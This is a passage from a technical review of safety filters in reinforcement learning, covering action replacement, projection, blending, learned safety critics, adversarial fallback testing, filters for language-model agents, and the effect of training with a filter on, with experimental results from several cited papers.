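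In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the set of safe actions, and that small numerical errors made the optimisation fail. The usual remedy is to finish the last valid plan or hand control to the fallback policy. The researchers also suggest that future filters project unsafe actions to a point some way inside the safe range instead of onto its border.

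If the mask rules out every action, the agent has nothing to choose, so a masked agent also needs a fallback policy. If the model contains no safe action, no shield can be computed. In that case, Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement if the application allows it.

### A comparison on two simulated tasks

Krasowski and colleagues also compared the methods in two simulated tasks. One was to keep a pendulum upright, and the other was to hold a drone at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone could move only in a vertical plane. They trained agents with the standard algorithms TD3, SAC, DQN and PPO, testing PPO with both discrete and continuous actions, and repeated each training run ten times. All the filters used the same safe set, so any difference came from the override, not the monitor.

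No filtered agent violated the safety rule. On the drone task, agents earned more reward during training with random replacement than with projection or masking, averaged over the algorithms. The table gives the average reward of trained drones in 30 test episodes, with the intervention rate in brackets. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Training algorithm | No filter | Random safe action | Fallback policy | Projection |
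|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.31 (47%) |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.34 (46%) |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.15 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) | −0.20 (52%) |

Three of the four unfiltered agents had violation rates of 94% to 96% and also did the task badly, so adding a filter did not make their task performance worse. The fourth, PPO with discrete actions, learned to be safe without a filter. Random replacement hardly reduced its reward, while projection and the fallback policy reduced it a lot.

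Projection had the highest intervention rate in every row, but the ranking by reward varied. Random replacement earned the highest reward in three rows and the lowest of the three filters in the first. Masking, whose intervention rate isn't comparable, earned more reward than all three with TD3 (−0.16) and less than all three with continuous PPO (−0.43).

Some filtered agents still proposed an unsafe action about half the time, even though all of them had trained with their filter on. Deducting reward for each override during training lowered the intervention rate, for example from 41% to 1% for discrete PPO with the fallback policy.

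Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement, and would use projection mainly where a barrier function or predictive controller already exists. Their results come from two small balancing tasks, which are weak evidence for a general ranking, and they call for tests on more complex tasks. It is also unclear which replacement action is best. In energy management, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) got better results from a fallback policy than from random safe actions.

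### Chattering

Some loss of performance comes from the safety guarantee itself. Krasowski gives the example of a vehicle that has to slow down to let a moving obstacle pass in front of it, and so reaches its goal later than one with a weaker guarantee. Other losses arise because the agent doesn't take the filter into account.

Suppose the car must never exceed 6 m/s, and its policy, learned without a filter, is to accelerate at 2 m/s² whenever the road is clear. At 6 m/s the filter rejects this action and switches to full braking, which slows the car to 5 m/s in half a second. Accelerating back to 6 m/s is then safe, so the filter allows the agent's action. Half a second later it brakes again. The car keeps alternating rapidly between full acceleration and full braking, which is called chattering, for as long as the road is clear, because a fixed policy proposes the same action every time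 it returns to the same state. The car never breaks the limit, but it averages 5.5 m/s and the ride is very uncomfortable. In a simulation by Wabersich and colleagues, a pendulum's torque jumped back and forth in a similar way under a switching filter.

Projection prevents the chattering in this example because the nearest safe acceleration at 6 m/s is zero, so the car holds its speed. But the projection filter overrides the agent at every step, whereas the switching filter did so at every other step. The intervention rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a filter disturbs the system. The example also suggests that projection had such high intervention rates in the benchmark partly because it keeps the system at the edge of what is allowed, where the agent's next proposal is also likely to be unsafe.

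Smooth control doesn't always get the task done either. If the obstacle blocks the road, projection brings the car to a gentle stop in front of it. The agent keeps choosing to accelerate, the filter keeps overriding that choice, and the car never reaches its destination.

### Blending instead of switching

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the abrupt switch with a gradual one. Their method, AutoSafe, carries out a weighted average of the agent's action and the fallback policy's action:

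(1 − λ) · a_agent + λ · a_fallback.

The weight λ depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1).

So λ is 0 at full margin and rises to 1 at the boundary. The number p controls how late it rises, and the agent learns p along with its policy. With p = 2, λ is 0.27 when half the margin is left and 0.62 when a fifth is left. If the agent always proposes 2 m/s² and the fallback policy always proposes −2, the car accelerates at 0.92 m/s² in the first case, brakes at 0.48 m/s² in the second, and brakes at the full 2 m/s² at the boundary.

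An average of two actions isn't necessarily safe. If the agent steers left around a tree and the fallback policy steers right, the average steers straight into it. AutoSafe therefore sets λ to 1 as soon as the monitor detects an imminent violation, which gives the fallback policy full control. The safety guarantee depends on this hard switch, as in an ordinary filter, and the blending is meant to make the switch rarely necessary.

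Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe on four simulated tasks, with five training runs per task, and it had no violations. On a drone with twelve state variables, it reached an average return of 741. A filter that switched to a fallback policy got 17.5 with 50 violations, and a projection filter based on a barrier function got 132 with 877 violations. AutoSafe had a smaller advantage or none on the other tasks. The switching filter did slightly better at regulating blood glucose (−124 against −131). On a four-legged robot, AutoSafe averaged 2,015 and the switching filter 1,881, but both varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

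The filters that AutoSafe beat on the drone task were probably not sound for that drone, because they allowed violations, and a filter with a valid safe set and an accurate model should have none. AutoSafe also starts correcting earlier. A switching filter can also correct earlier if the designer gives it a larger margin, but Cao and colleagues found that a larger margin makes the filter more conservative, while a smaller one leads to more violations.

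A more controlled experiment used a pole balanced on a cart. The task was to hold the cart at one of three targets: the centre, 10 cm away or 20 cm away. The fallback policy always steered it towards the centre. With hard switching, the intervention rate fell at first, but for the two off-centre targets it stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and learning stalled. With blending, the agent relied less and less on the fallback policy for all three targets. Reliance also declined in three training runs on a physical cart-pole, which the method controlled safely at 50 decisions per second.

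All these agents trained with the blending in place, so they could adapt to the fallback policy's influence. A policy that had already finished training could not adapt, and the experiments don't show how well it would perform with blending. Blending also changes actions that were already safe, which a perfect filter would never do. If the model behind the fallback policy is too cautious, blending can still limit what the agent achieves.

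### Overrides that lead into unfamiliar states

An override can also disrupt the task after the danger has passed. Suppose a robot arm has learned to move straight to a basket, and the filter pushes it sideways around a bottle. The arm is now in a position that never occurred in its training data, so the policy's next actions may be useless.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. VLAs usually learn by imitating human demonstrations instead of by trial and error, but a reinforcement-learning policy can have the same problem if it has seen only a narrow range of states.

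Their remedy, InteR-VLA, doesn't change the filter but varies the demonstrations. In one version, a person guides the robot along curved paths or paths offset to the left or right, with no obstacle in the way. In the other, an obstacle blocks the direct path, and the person guides the robot over it or around either side. The first version doesn't require anyone to know the hazards in advance.

Huang and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a real robot arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer. An obstacle always blocked the direct path. The filter represented the gripper and the obstacle as ellipsoids and used a barrier function to replace each unsafe movement with the nearest safe one. Each policy learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more that were either ordinary or varied, depending on the condition. The table shows how many of 20 attempts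 completed the task.

| Model and task | No filter, ordinary demonstrations | Filter, ordinary demonstrations | Filter, varied paths | Filter, obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 6 | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| π0.5, drawer | 9 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 7 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 14 | 8 | 14 | 18 |

Without the filter, the robot hit the obstacle in every attempt, even when it completed the task, and the filter prevented all of these collisions. π0.5 rarely succeeded with the filter alone, but varied demonstrations restored most of its ability. GR00T N1.5 handled overrides better even without varied demonstrations, and on the sponge task the filter didn't reduce its success at all. With 20 attempts per condition, the differences between the two kinds of varied demonstration are too small to rank them, but a rise from 1 success to 13 or more is unlikely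 to be due to chance.

The benefit carried over to new positions and to obstacles of new sizes and types. In those cases, training on either kind of varied demonstration gave a success rate at least 20 percentage points higher than training on ordinary ones with the same filter. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When π0.5 learned from 100 obstacle-avoiding sponge demonstrations and 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of attempts, compared with 5% after ordinary demonstrations alone.

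Huang and colleagues support the idea with a short proof, though the robot trials are stronger evidence. The proof shows that if the new demonstrations resemble the states the robot visits under the filter more closely than the old ones do, adding them brings the dataset closer to those states. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show whether a given set of demonstrations meets the condition. The proof also treats the states visited under the filter as fixed, although a retrained policy will visit different ones.

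Römer and colleagues (2025) keep the robot out of unfamiliar states by braking along its planned path instead of leaving that path. Huang and colleagues point out that braking doesn't help when the robot has to go around something to finish the task.

Varied demonstrations can't replace the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for π0.5 on the sponge task, the policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of attempts, and the policy that had practised going around obstacles did so in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. The filter depends on a vision model to find the obstacle in the camera image and a depth camera to measure its shape.

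## Can a filter be learned when there is no reliable model?

The filters described so far use a model to predict where an action leads. Engineers often lack an accurate model for systems such as a soft silicone limb that bends when its wires heat up, or a walking robot whose feet keep striking the ground. They can instead train a neural network, known as a safety critic, to estimate from experience how close an action will bring the system to failure. But the critic's estimates can be wrong, so the safety proof for filters no longer holds automatically.

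### How a safety critic learns

A safety critic Q(s, a) estimates the smallest safety margin that will ever occur if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. For the invented car, the margin g is the gap to the obstacle. An ordinary critic in reinforcement learning estimates the sum of future rewards, but a sum would be misleading here because a long stretch of safe driving could offset a crash.

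If s′ is the state that follows, Q satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = min{ g(s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

*CrossSafe* (2026) gives the same equation for the value of a state. This is the earlier reachability calculation without disturbances, but training doesn't need the equations of motion. The system takes an action, and the algorithm observes the next state and its margin. The algorithm then calculates the equation's right-hand side from its current estimates and moves Q(s, a) a little towards the result.

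In this form the equation can have many solutions. Suppose a car is parked 5 m from a wall and can only stay there. The equation becomes Q = min{5, Q}, which holds for every number up to 5. If the critic starts with a guess of 1, no amount of training will correct it. In 2019, Fisac and colleagues solved this problem with a discount factor γ below 1. In the form that Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, use, the equation is

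Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · g(s′) + γ · min{ g(s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

This version has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. For the parked car with γ = 0.9, a guess of 1 rises to 1.4, then 1.76, and gradually approaches 5. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that the solution approaches the true worst margin as γ approaches 1.

For any smaller γ, however, the critic gives too much weight to the present margin. When the hypothetical car, 10 m from the obstacle, accelerates from 6 m/s to 7 m/s, the true worst margin is −4 m. A perfectly trained critic gives −3.72 m with γ = 0.99 and −1.52 m with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.8 it gives +0.40 m, so the filter would let the car accelerate into a crash. Any error from discounting makes an action look safer than it is.

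*FAITH* (2026), which trains such a critic for systems with many state variables, therefore calls its threshold a practical estimate instead of a formal certificate. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that is meant to preserve the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Its numerical results closely match conventional reachability calculations.

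### Turning the critic into a filter

A threshold ε turns the critic into a filter. The filter allows the agent's action a in state s if Q(s, a) ≥ ε, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q. With an exact, undiscounted critic and ε = 0, this is a perfect filter, and the critic supplies both the monitor and the fallback policy.

A learned critic's errors matter most near the boundary of the safe set, where Q is close to zero and a small error can change its sign. If the critic overestimates every margin by half a metre, the error changes nothing when the margin is 100 m. But for the car at 10 m, it raises the highest acceleration that passes the filter from −0.33 m/s² to zero. The car can then hold its speed for another step, after which even full braking can't prevent a crash. An underestimate of the same size would only make the car brake harder than necessary.

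Two things make such errors more likely to do harm. First, the task often pushes the system towards the boundary, as when an agent earns more reward by driving faster. Second, the fallback policy picks the action with the highest estimate, which favours actions that the critic overrates. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) counters this by training two critics and using the lower estimate. It trains its filter on imagined runs in a learned model, and ends any run that reaches a state unlike those in the training data.

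Raising ε also helps, because the filter then intervenes while the estimated margin is still positive. But calculating the right ε requires knowing how large the critic's errors are.

### Learning from failures

In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) use ordinary Q-learning, which adds up rewards, instead of the worst-margin equation. They design the reward so that the sum separates safe states from those where failure is unavoidable. Each step outside the failure set earns up to one point, with more for being farther from danger. Entering the failure set at step t subtracts 1/(γ^t(1 − γ)) points.

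The penalty grows with t because discounting shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a fixed penalty 20 steps away would count for only 12% of its size. The growing penalty always outweighs the points the system collects before it fails. The exact value is therefore positive wherever the system can stay safe and negative wherever failure is unavoidable, so in theory the threshold is zero.

In practice, Sue and colleagues needed a much higher threshold. In one simulation, a car had to reach a goal without entering a circular zone in the middle of the area. They searched over settings and chose a threshold of 67.38. The filtered agent had no violations in ten training runs and an average return of 7.1. Two other methods without violations had average returns of 2.8 and −2.1. The agent without a safety mechanism averaged 46.4, but fewer than 2% of its episodes were free of violations.

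The same filter also worked with policies it hadn't trained alongside, including one that chose actions at random. Of four such policies, only one had any violations, in 1.2% of its episodes.

Sue and colleagues then tried the method on a real silicone limb that had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. They trained the filter in a simulator learned from data, whose typical prediction error was about 15 degrees. With a threshold of 90, the limb stayed within its limit during a fixed sequence of movements, though Sue and colleagues describe the filter as very conservative. A high threshold can evidently make up for a poor critic, but the threshold that works depends on the system, and Sue and colleagues concede that they have no guarantee once the critic is imperfect.

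Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, don't estimate a margin at all. Their method, ADVICE, classifies pairs of a state and an action by their similarity to earlier ones:

1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes without protection. A pair counts as unsafe if a failure followed immediately, and as safe if it led to a state that counts as progress on the task or was the first in an episode. The method leaves out all other pairs.
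2. A neural network called a contrastive autoencoder learns to convert each pair into a short list of numbers. Training pulls pairs with the same label together and pushes safe and unsafe pairs apart.
3. When the agent proposes an action, the filter looks up the five nearest recorded pairs. At the default setting, the action passes if at least four of them are safe.
4. If the action fails, the filter tests a grid of alternatives and picks the one with the highest expected reward among those that pass.

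The required number of safe neighbours varies between three and five. It rises when the last three episodes had clearly more failures than the last 25, and falls when they had clearly fewer.

Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on simulated robots that had to avoid obstacles, with five training runs per task. They report about 50% fewer violations than with other methods for safe exploration. The robots took longer routes around obstacles and earned less reward, but the reward gap nearly closed when episodes were twice as long. A filter trained on one layout cut violations by more than half on a similar one.

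ADVICE offers much weaker protection than a filter with a valid safe set. If none of the alternatives passes, it carries out the agent's original action. The labels also depend only on what happens one step later. If the invented car accelerates and crashes three steps later, ADVICE leaves the acceleration out of its training data, even though that action made the crash unavoidable. Bethell and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of misclassification, but it covers only how well the network separates the two labels, so it doesn't help if the danger isn't reflected in the labels.

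Both methods need failures to learn from. A simulator can provide them harmlessly, as it did for the silicone limb. On a real machine, each failure could cause damage before the filter offers any protection. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes a similar difficulty for learned reachability, which needs many samples for a good estimate and is therefore hard to make safe when attempts are limited.

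### Staying where predictions are reliable

One way to reduce real failures is to learn a model from data and let the agent crash in simulation. The filter must then allow for the model's mistakes. Curi and colleagues did this in 2022 with confidence-based filters. They used a model with uncertainty estimates to derive a backup policy that was safe for the real system with high probability, and they adjusted the agent's actions just enough to keep recovery possible. That guarantee depends on the uncertainty estimates being right.

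*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) scales a related idea up to a simulated walking robot. "Dyna-style" means the algorithm learns a model and then trains on simulated experience from it. The paper's method, Dyna-SAuR, trains several neural networks to predict the next state. Where their predictions disagree, the model probably has too little data. The filter learns to avoid these uncertain regions as well as the failure set. As the filtered agent collects more data, the uncertain regions shrink, and the next filter can be less restrictive.

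This filter doesn't score one action at a time. In each state it draws a boundary through the space of possible actions and permits those on one side, where

w · a ≥ b.

The boundary is a hyperplane, which is a point for one action variable, a line for two and a plane for three. If the agent's action lies on the wrong side, the filter projects it onto the permitted side.

Eisele and colleagues found that learning w and b directly, as an earlier method did, did not produce a reliable filter. Many pairs of w and b describe the same boundary, and some boundaries do not pass through the set of available actions. Dyna-SAuR's network instead outputs a vector u of length less than 1. The direction of u gives w, and its length determines b. A longer u forbids more actions.

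For the invented car, let −1 stand for full braking and 1 for full acceleration. An output of u = −0.25 permits everything from −1 to 0.5, and u = −0.75 permits only −1 to −0.5, which means braking at 1 m/s² or harder. During training, the network receives a point for every step that stays safe and certain, a large penalty for leaving that region, and a small penalty for a long u, to discourage needless restrictions.

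The training also addresses errors near the boundary. A neural network is usually most accurate where it has the most data, so Eisele and colleagues start many simulated runs a few steps before an earlier failure. Failures increased when they didn't choose starting states this way.

Dyna-SAuR was tested on a pole balanced on a cart, where the goal lay at the edge of the permitted range, and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six action variables. The three comparison methods failed at least 100 times as often during training as Dyna-SAuR, which failed at most once per training run on the cart-pole task. Dyna-SAuR earned more reward than the other two methods with safety mechanisms on the cart-pole task and matched the better of them on the walker. A model-based method without any safety mechanism earned more on both tasks.

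The failure count excludes failures during initial data collection. On the cart-pole task, Eisele and colleagues collected 30,000 steps without safety constraints, using a stabilising controller with added noise and a random action at every second step. Logs from an existing controller could replace these data. The comparison is still fair in this respect, since the other methods had the same number of steps before counting began. But the result doesn't show that a robot could learn safely from scratch.

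The filter's safety depends on the model being accurate wherever the networks agree. Eisele and colleagues checked this in one cart-pole training run by comparing the model's predictions with the simulator over a grid of states. Every prediction in the region that counted as certain had an error below 0.01. Many predictions outside that region were also accurate, so the measure was cautious. The check covered only single-step predictions on a task with four state variables. On the walker, the agent's performance soon stopped improving, which Eisele and colleagues take as a sign that the method explores poorly with many state variables.

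### Limiting the risk of a whole run

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn a probability of failure instead of a margin. As with classical shields, the designer writes a safety rule, and an automaton tracks whether the system has broken it. The method trains a task policy to maximize reward and a backup policy solely to minimize the probability of a violation. At step t, the filter permits an action if the probability of ever breaking the rule is below ε_t, assuming that the backup policy takes over after that action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

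The limits ε_t add up to at most ε, the permitted risk of the whole run, so small risks can't accumulate past ε. They did under the simpler probabilistic shield, which let an agent take the same action four times, with a 0.1 probability of failure each time. Dividing that shield's total limit of 0.1 equally over the four steps gives 0.025 per step, so the filter never permits the action even once, which would be acceptable. Goodall and Belardinelli find an equal division too cautious in general and also try carrying unused risk forward to later steps.

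They prove that the whole run stays within ε if the backup policy is good enough from the starting states and the filter's risk check is correct. How far the check can be trusted depends on what the designer knows:

- In exact mode, the designer knows all transition probabilities and computes the risk in advance. The guarantee holds from the first step of training.
- In model-based mode, the algorithm estimates these probabilities by counting transitions. The guarantee holds with high probability, but only after enough visits to every combination of state and action.
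- In model-free mode, the algorithm learns the risk directly. The guarantee applies once learning has converged, so it doesn't cover the training period.

In model-based mode, the number of visits for each combination grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the number of steps within which a danger must become apparent and ε′ is the permitted error in the risk. With 100 states, H = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, that is 100 million visits per combination, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

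The separate backup policy also matters. In Recovery RL, an earlier method, the critic estimates the risk under the combined task and recovery policies. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that the safe set of a particular policy is generally smaller than the largest safe set. A filter built on such a critic may therefore reject actions from which a better backup policy could recover.

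RECREG almost always met the required safety probability in small simulated worlds, each tested with ten training runs. The exceptions were mostly in worlds with more states. Goodall and Belardinelli also extended it to the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG scored higher than the other methods and had a low violation rate. This version uses a neural network to predict what happens next, so the guarantee holds only if those predictions are accurate enough.

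### Starting from a safe backup

Some methods begin with a small region, such as all parked positions, where a trusted backup controller can keep the system safe. The agent must then learn which other states let it return to that region without failing.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value that rewards only the first safe arrival in the base set and is higher for earlier arrivals. Discounting therefore changes the size of the value but not which states have a positive one. This avoids the problem with the safety Bellman equation, where a low γ could make an unsafe action look safe.

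If the system has no randomness, a positive exact value means that the policy will reach the base set safely, and the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. With randomness, a positive value means only that the policy has some chance of doing so. A trusted backup can also protect the system from the start of training, as long as the filter allows only actions after which the backup is known to work. If a neural network estimates the states from which the backup works, that estimate needs checking before deployment. Some designs, such as the one in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keep a mathematical structure that makes this check possible.

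### Testing the fallback against an adversary

A learned fallback policy may fail just when the filter switches to it. Gameplay filters, which Nguyen, Hsu, Fisac and colleagues developed, therefore test the policy in simulation at every step. The filter simulates the proposed action, then runs the fallback policy against an adversary that tries to cause a failure, for example by pushing the robot. It allows the action only if the fallback policy prevents a failure.

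The gameplay filter resembles model predictive shielding, which also simulates a fixed fallback policy, but both its fallback and the disturbances the fallback has to withstand are learned. It can catch mistakes that a critic would miss, because it simulates the fallback's actions instead of relying on the critic's single number. However, it needs a simulator that runs fast enough during use. Surviving the simulated game proves only that the fallback can handle this adversary, in this simulator, for the length of the simulation.

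The strength of the adversary is therefore crucial. *MAGICS* (2024) trains the fallback policy and the adversary together and proves that training converges. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which uses this algorithm to build filters for competing robots, describes the result as a local solution, so a very different adversary might still defeat the fallback. In tests of a four-legged robot under tugging forces, policies trained with *MAGICS* were consistently more robust than those from a method that didn't train against an adversary.

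### Filters for language-model agents

Pandya and colleagues apply the same construction to agents built on large language models, which act by producing text, such as a command to buy something or steer left. The true state is the state of the world, including a user's bank balance or the positions of cars, but the filter uses a numerical summary of the agent's recent observations and actions. Failure is defined by outcomes rather than wording. For a shopping assistant, the failure set could contain every bank balance below the user's monthly living costs, and the margin is the distance from that limit. A safety critic trained with the discounted equation estimates the worst future margin for each proposed output. When it predicts a failure, a learned fallback policy supplies a different output instead of a refusal, because refusing to act can itself be dangerous, as when a car is heading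 for an obstacle. Pandya and colleagues tested the method in simulations of driving, online shopping and advice to a human driver. They report that it detected unsafe behaviour more accurately than filters trained on text labels or one-step outcomes, and balanced safety and task performance better than filters that only block outputs. One filter can serve several language models without access to their weights. However, if two situations look the same in the text but differ in the world, the filter can't distinguish them, and its estimate may be wrong for one of them.

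## Should the filter be on while the agent trains?

An engineer can train an agent without a filter and add one before deployment, or keep the filter on from the first training step. Some researchers hold that a filter hinders exploration during training and lowers the agent's final performance. The agent may also come to depend on the filter, because it never has to avoid danger by itself. Other researchers point out that the filter prevents crashes during training, which matters most on a real machine, and that the agent can learn faster if it doesn't waste time on failed runs.

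A filter also changes what the agent's actions do. An agent that learned without the filter can't allow for this, which is why the car in the chattering example kept proposing to accelerate at its speed limit. If the car trains with the filter, it loses speed after every such proposal and can learn to hold 6 m/s instead.

### What the learner records

A learning algorithm uses records of experience, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A filter may replace the action the agent proposed before the system executes it, so the designer has to decide whether to record the proposed action or the executed one.

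Take the invented car at 6 m/s, 10 m from an obstacle. The agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², and a projection filter replaces this with braking at 0.33 m/s². In the next half second the car moves 2.92 m. If the agent earns one point per metre, there are three common ways to record this step:

- Proposed action: accelerating at 2 m/s² earned 2.92 points.
- Executed action: braking at 0.33 m/s² earned 2.92 points.
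- Proposed action with a penalty: accelerating at 2 m/s² earned 2.92 points, minus a penalty for the override.

The penalty can be constant or grow with the size of the override. A common choice is w · (a − â)², where a is the proposed action, â is the executed action and w is a weight. With w = 0.1, the car's penalty is 0.54 points.

If the learner records the proposed action, it treats the filter as part of the environment and learns what happens after each proposal. Recording the executed action instead gives it accurate data about the car itself but none on unsafe proposals, so its estimates for them are guesses.

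On-policy algorithms such as PPO can't use executed actions properly, because they learn from actions that the current policy chose and use the probability of each choice in their calculations. If the filter chose the action, that probability is misleading. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, therefore say that on-policy algorithms must record the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can learn from actions that another policy chose, so they can use either the proposed or the executed action.

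Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared these choices in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents with PPO or SAC, ten for each combination of settings. On a task of keeping a pendulum upright, where the maximum return was 1,000, PPO averaged 988 when it recorded proposed actions. When it recorded executed actions, it averaged 851 with the filter on and 307 with the filter off. In a two-dimensional simulation of spacecraft docking, PPO agents that recorded executed actions never docked. SAC did equally well on the pendulum with either record.

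Hamilton and colleagues also describe storing two records for each override, though they didn't test this. One record contains the replacement action and its real result, and the other contains the unsafe action the agent proposed and an estimate of its result.

### When many proposals have the same effect

Recording the proposed action also has a drawback. For the car at 10 m, a projection filter changes every proposal above −0.33 m/s² to −0.33 m/s², so proposals of 0, 1 and 2 m/s² all lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

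Aliasing matters because many algorithms improve a policy by following a slope. A critic Q(s, a) estimates the future reward after each proposal, and training shifts the policy towards proposals with a higher estimate. For a policy π that picks one definite action in each state and has adjustable parameters θ, the direction of improvement is the average of

∇θ π(s) · ∇a Q(s, a).

The first factor is how the proposal changes with the parameters, and the second is how the estimate changes with the proposal. An accurate critic gives the same estimate for all proposals with the same effect, so among those proposals the second factor is zero, and so is the product.

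Suppose the best action for the car is to brake at 1 m/s². If the policy proposes to brake at 0.5 m/s², the slope points towards harder braking. If it proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², there is no slope to indicate that braking would be better. Random exploration helps only if it sometimes produces a proposal below −0.33 m/s². With several action variables, the agent loses only the part of the slope perpendicular to the boundary of the safe actions and keeps the part along it.

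Some researchers try to avoid this by making the filter the last step of the policy and calculating the slope through it. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, so it is no longer flat. However, the slope now also depends on how much the executed action changes when the proposal changes. The car's executed action doesn't change at all, so the slope is still zero. Markgraf and colleagues argue that this version is worse for learning because the slope always vanishes. When the filter is treated as part of the environment, the slope vanishes only if the critic is accurate, and a real critic's errors can leave some slope to follow.

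They compared the two approaches on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. They did seven training runs for each setting. With TD3, whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, the two approaches did about equally well on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better, because several runs of the other approach failed to converge. With A2C, whose policy samples actions from a probability distribution, the two approaches are mathematically identical, and the results matched.

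An override penalty restores the agent's incentive to move towards the safe range. With the squared penalty, the car loses more reward for proposing 2 m/s² than for proposing 1 m/s². The penalty considerably improved A2C's results on the pendulum and the quadrotor, and slightly improved them on the energy task. It made them slightly worse on the obstacle task, where the shortest route passes close to the obstacles. Good proposals there are close to unsafe ones, so it is hard to choose a penalty weight that discourages only the unsafe ones. On the pendulum, too large a weight badly hurt performance in some cases.

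Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates future penalties for policies that include the filter. With either this critic or a simpler penalty on each proposed action, these policies did at least as well with TD3 as policies trained with a penalty in the filtered environment, but they needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

### The filtered environment

Oh and colleagues dispute the claim that filtering must lower final performance. They define a filtered environment, in which the filter counts as part of the world. If φ(s, a) is the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a in state s, then the new transition probabilities and rewards are

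P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)),
R_φ(s, a) = R(s, φ(s, a)).

Their theorem makes three claims about a perfect filter, one that keeps the system in the largest safe set and changes only actions that would leave it:

- **Safe learning.** The system never leaves the largest safe set during training, whichever learning algorithm the designer uses.
- **Convergence.** An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
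- **Optimality.** Suppose a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment. If it then acts through the same filter in the real environment, it comes within ε of the best return that any policy can achieve there with zero probability of failure.

Safe learning follows from the induction in the first section, because every run starts in the safe set.

Convergence holds because the filtered environment is an MDP. Its transition probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and the proposed action, and they don't change over time. A convergence proof for ordinary MDPs therefore also applies here, as long as its other conditions hold, such as the agent trying each action often enough.

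For optimality, the proof compares two equations. In the real environment, the best return that a safe policy can achieve from state s satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] },

where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. The equation for the filtered environment is

V(s) = max over all proposals a of { R(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is now the state that follows the executed action. A perfect filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged. The actions that come out of the filter are therefore exactly the safe ones. For the car, proposals from −2 to 2 m/s² go in, and actions from −2 to −0.33 m/s² come out. Both equations therefore choose the maximum from the same options. Since γ is below 1, each has only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal. A policy's return in the filtered environment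 is also, by definition, the return of its executed actions in the real one, which completes the proof.

The proof holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one. It would still hold if the filter switched to full braking instead of using projection, although the agent might learn at a different speed.

The theorem requires a perfect filter that stays the same over time, and training runs that start in the largest safe set. The environment's dynamics and rewards must also stay the same, the rewards must be bounded, and the same filter must remain on after training.

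Even under these assumptions, the theorem describes only what happens in the limit and gives no bound on how long learning takes. It guarantees that the filter doesn't remove the best safe policy from the options, but a particular algorithm may still fail to find that policy. Markgraf and colleagues note that algorithms rarely find an optimal policy when states and actions are continuous, and action aliasing can make the search harder.

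### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing the surrounding walls. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside the walls. Its sensors produced 72 numbers per step in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for a grid-based reachability calculation.

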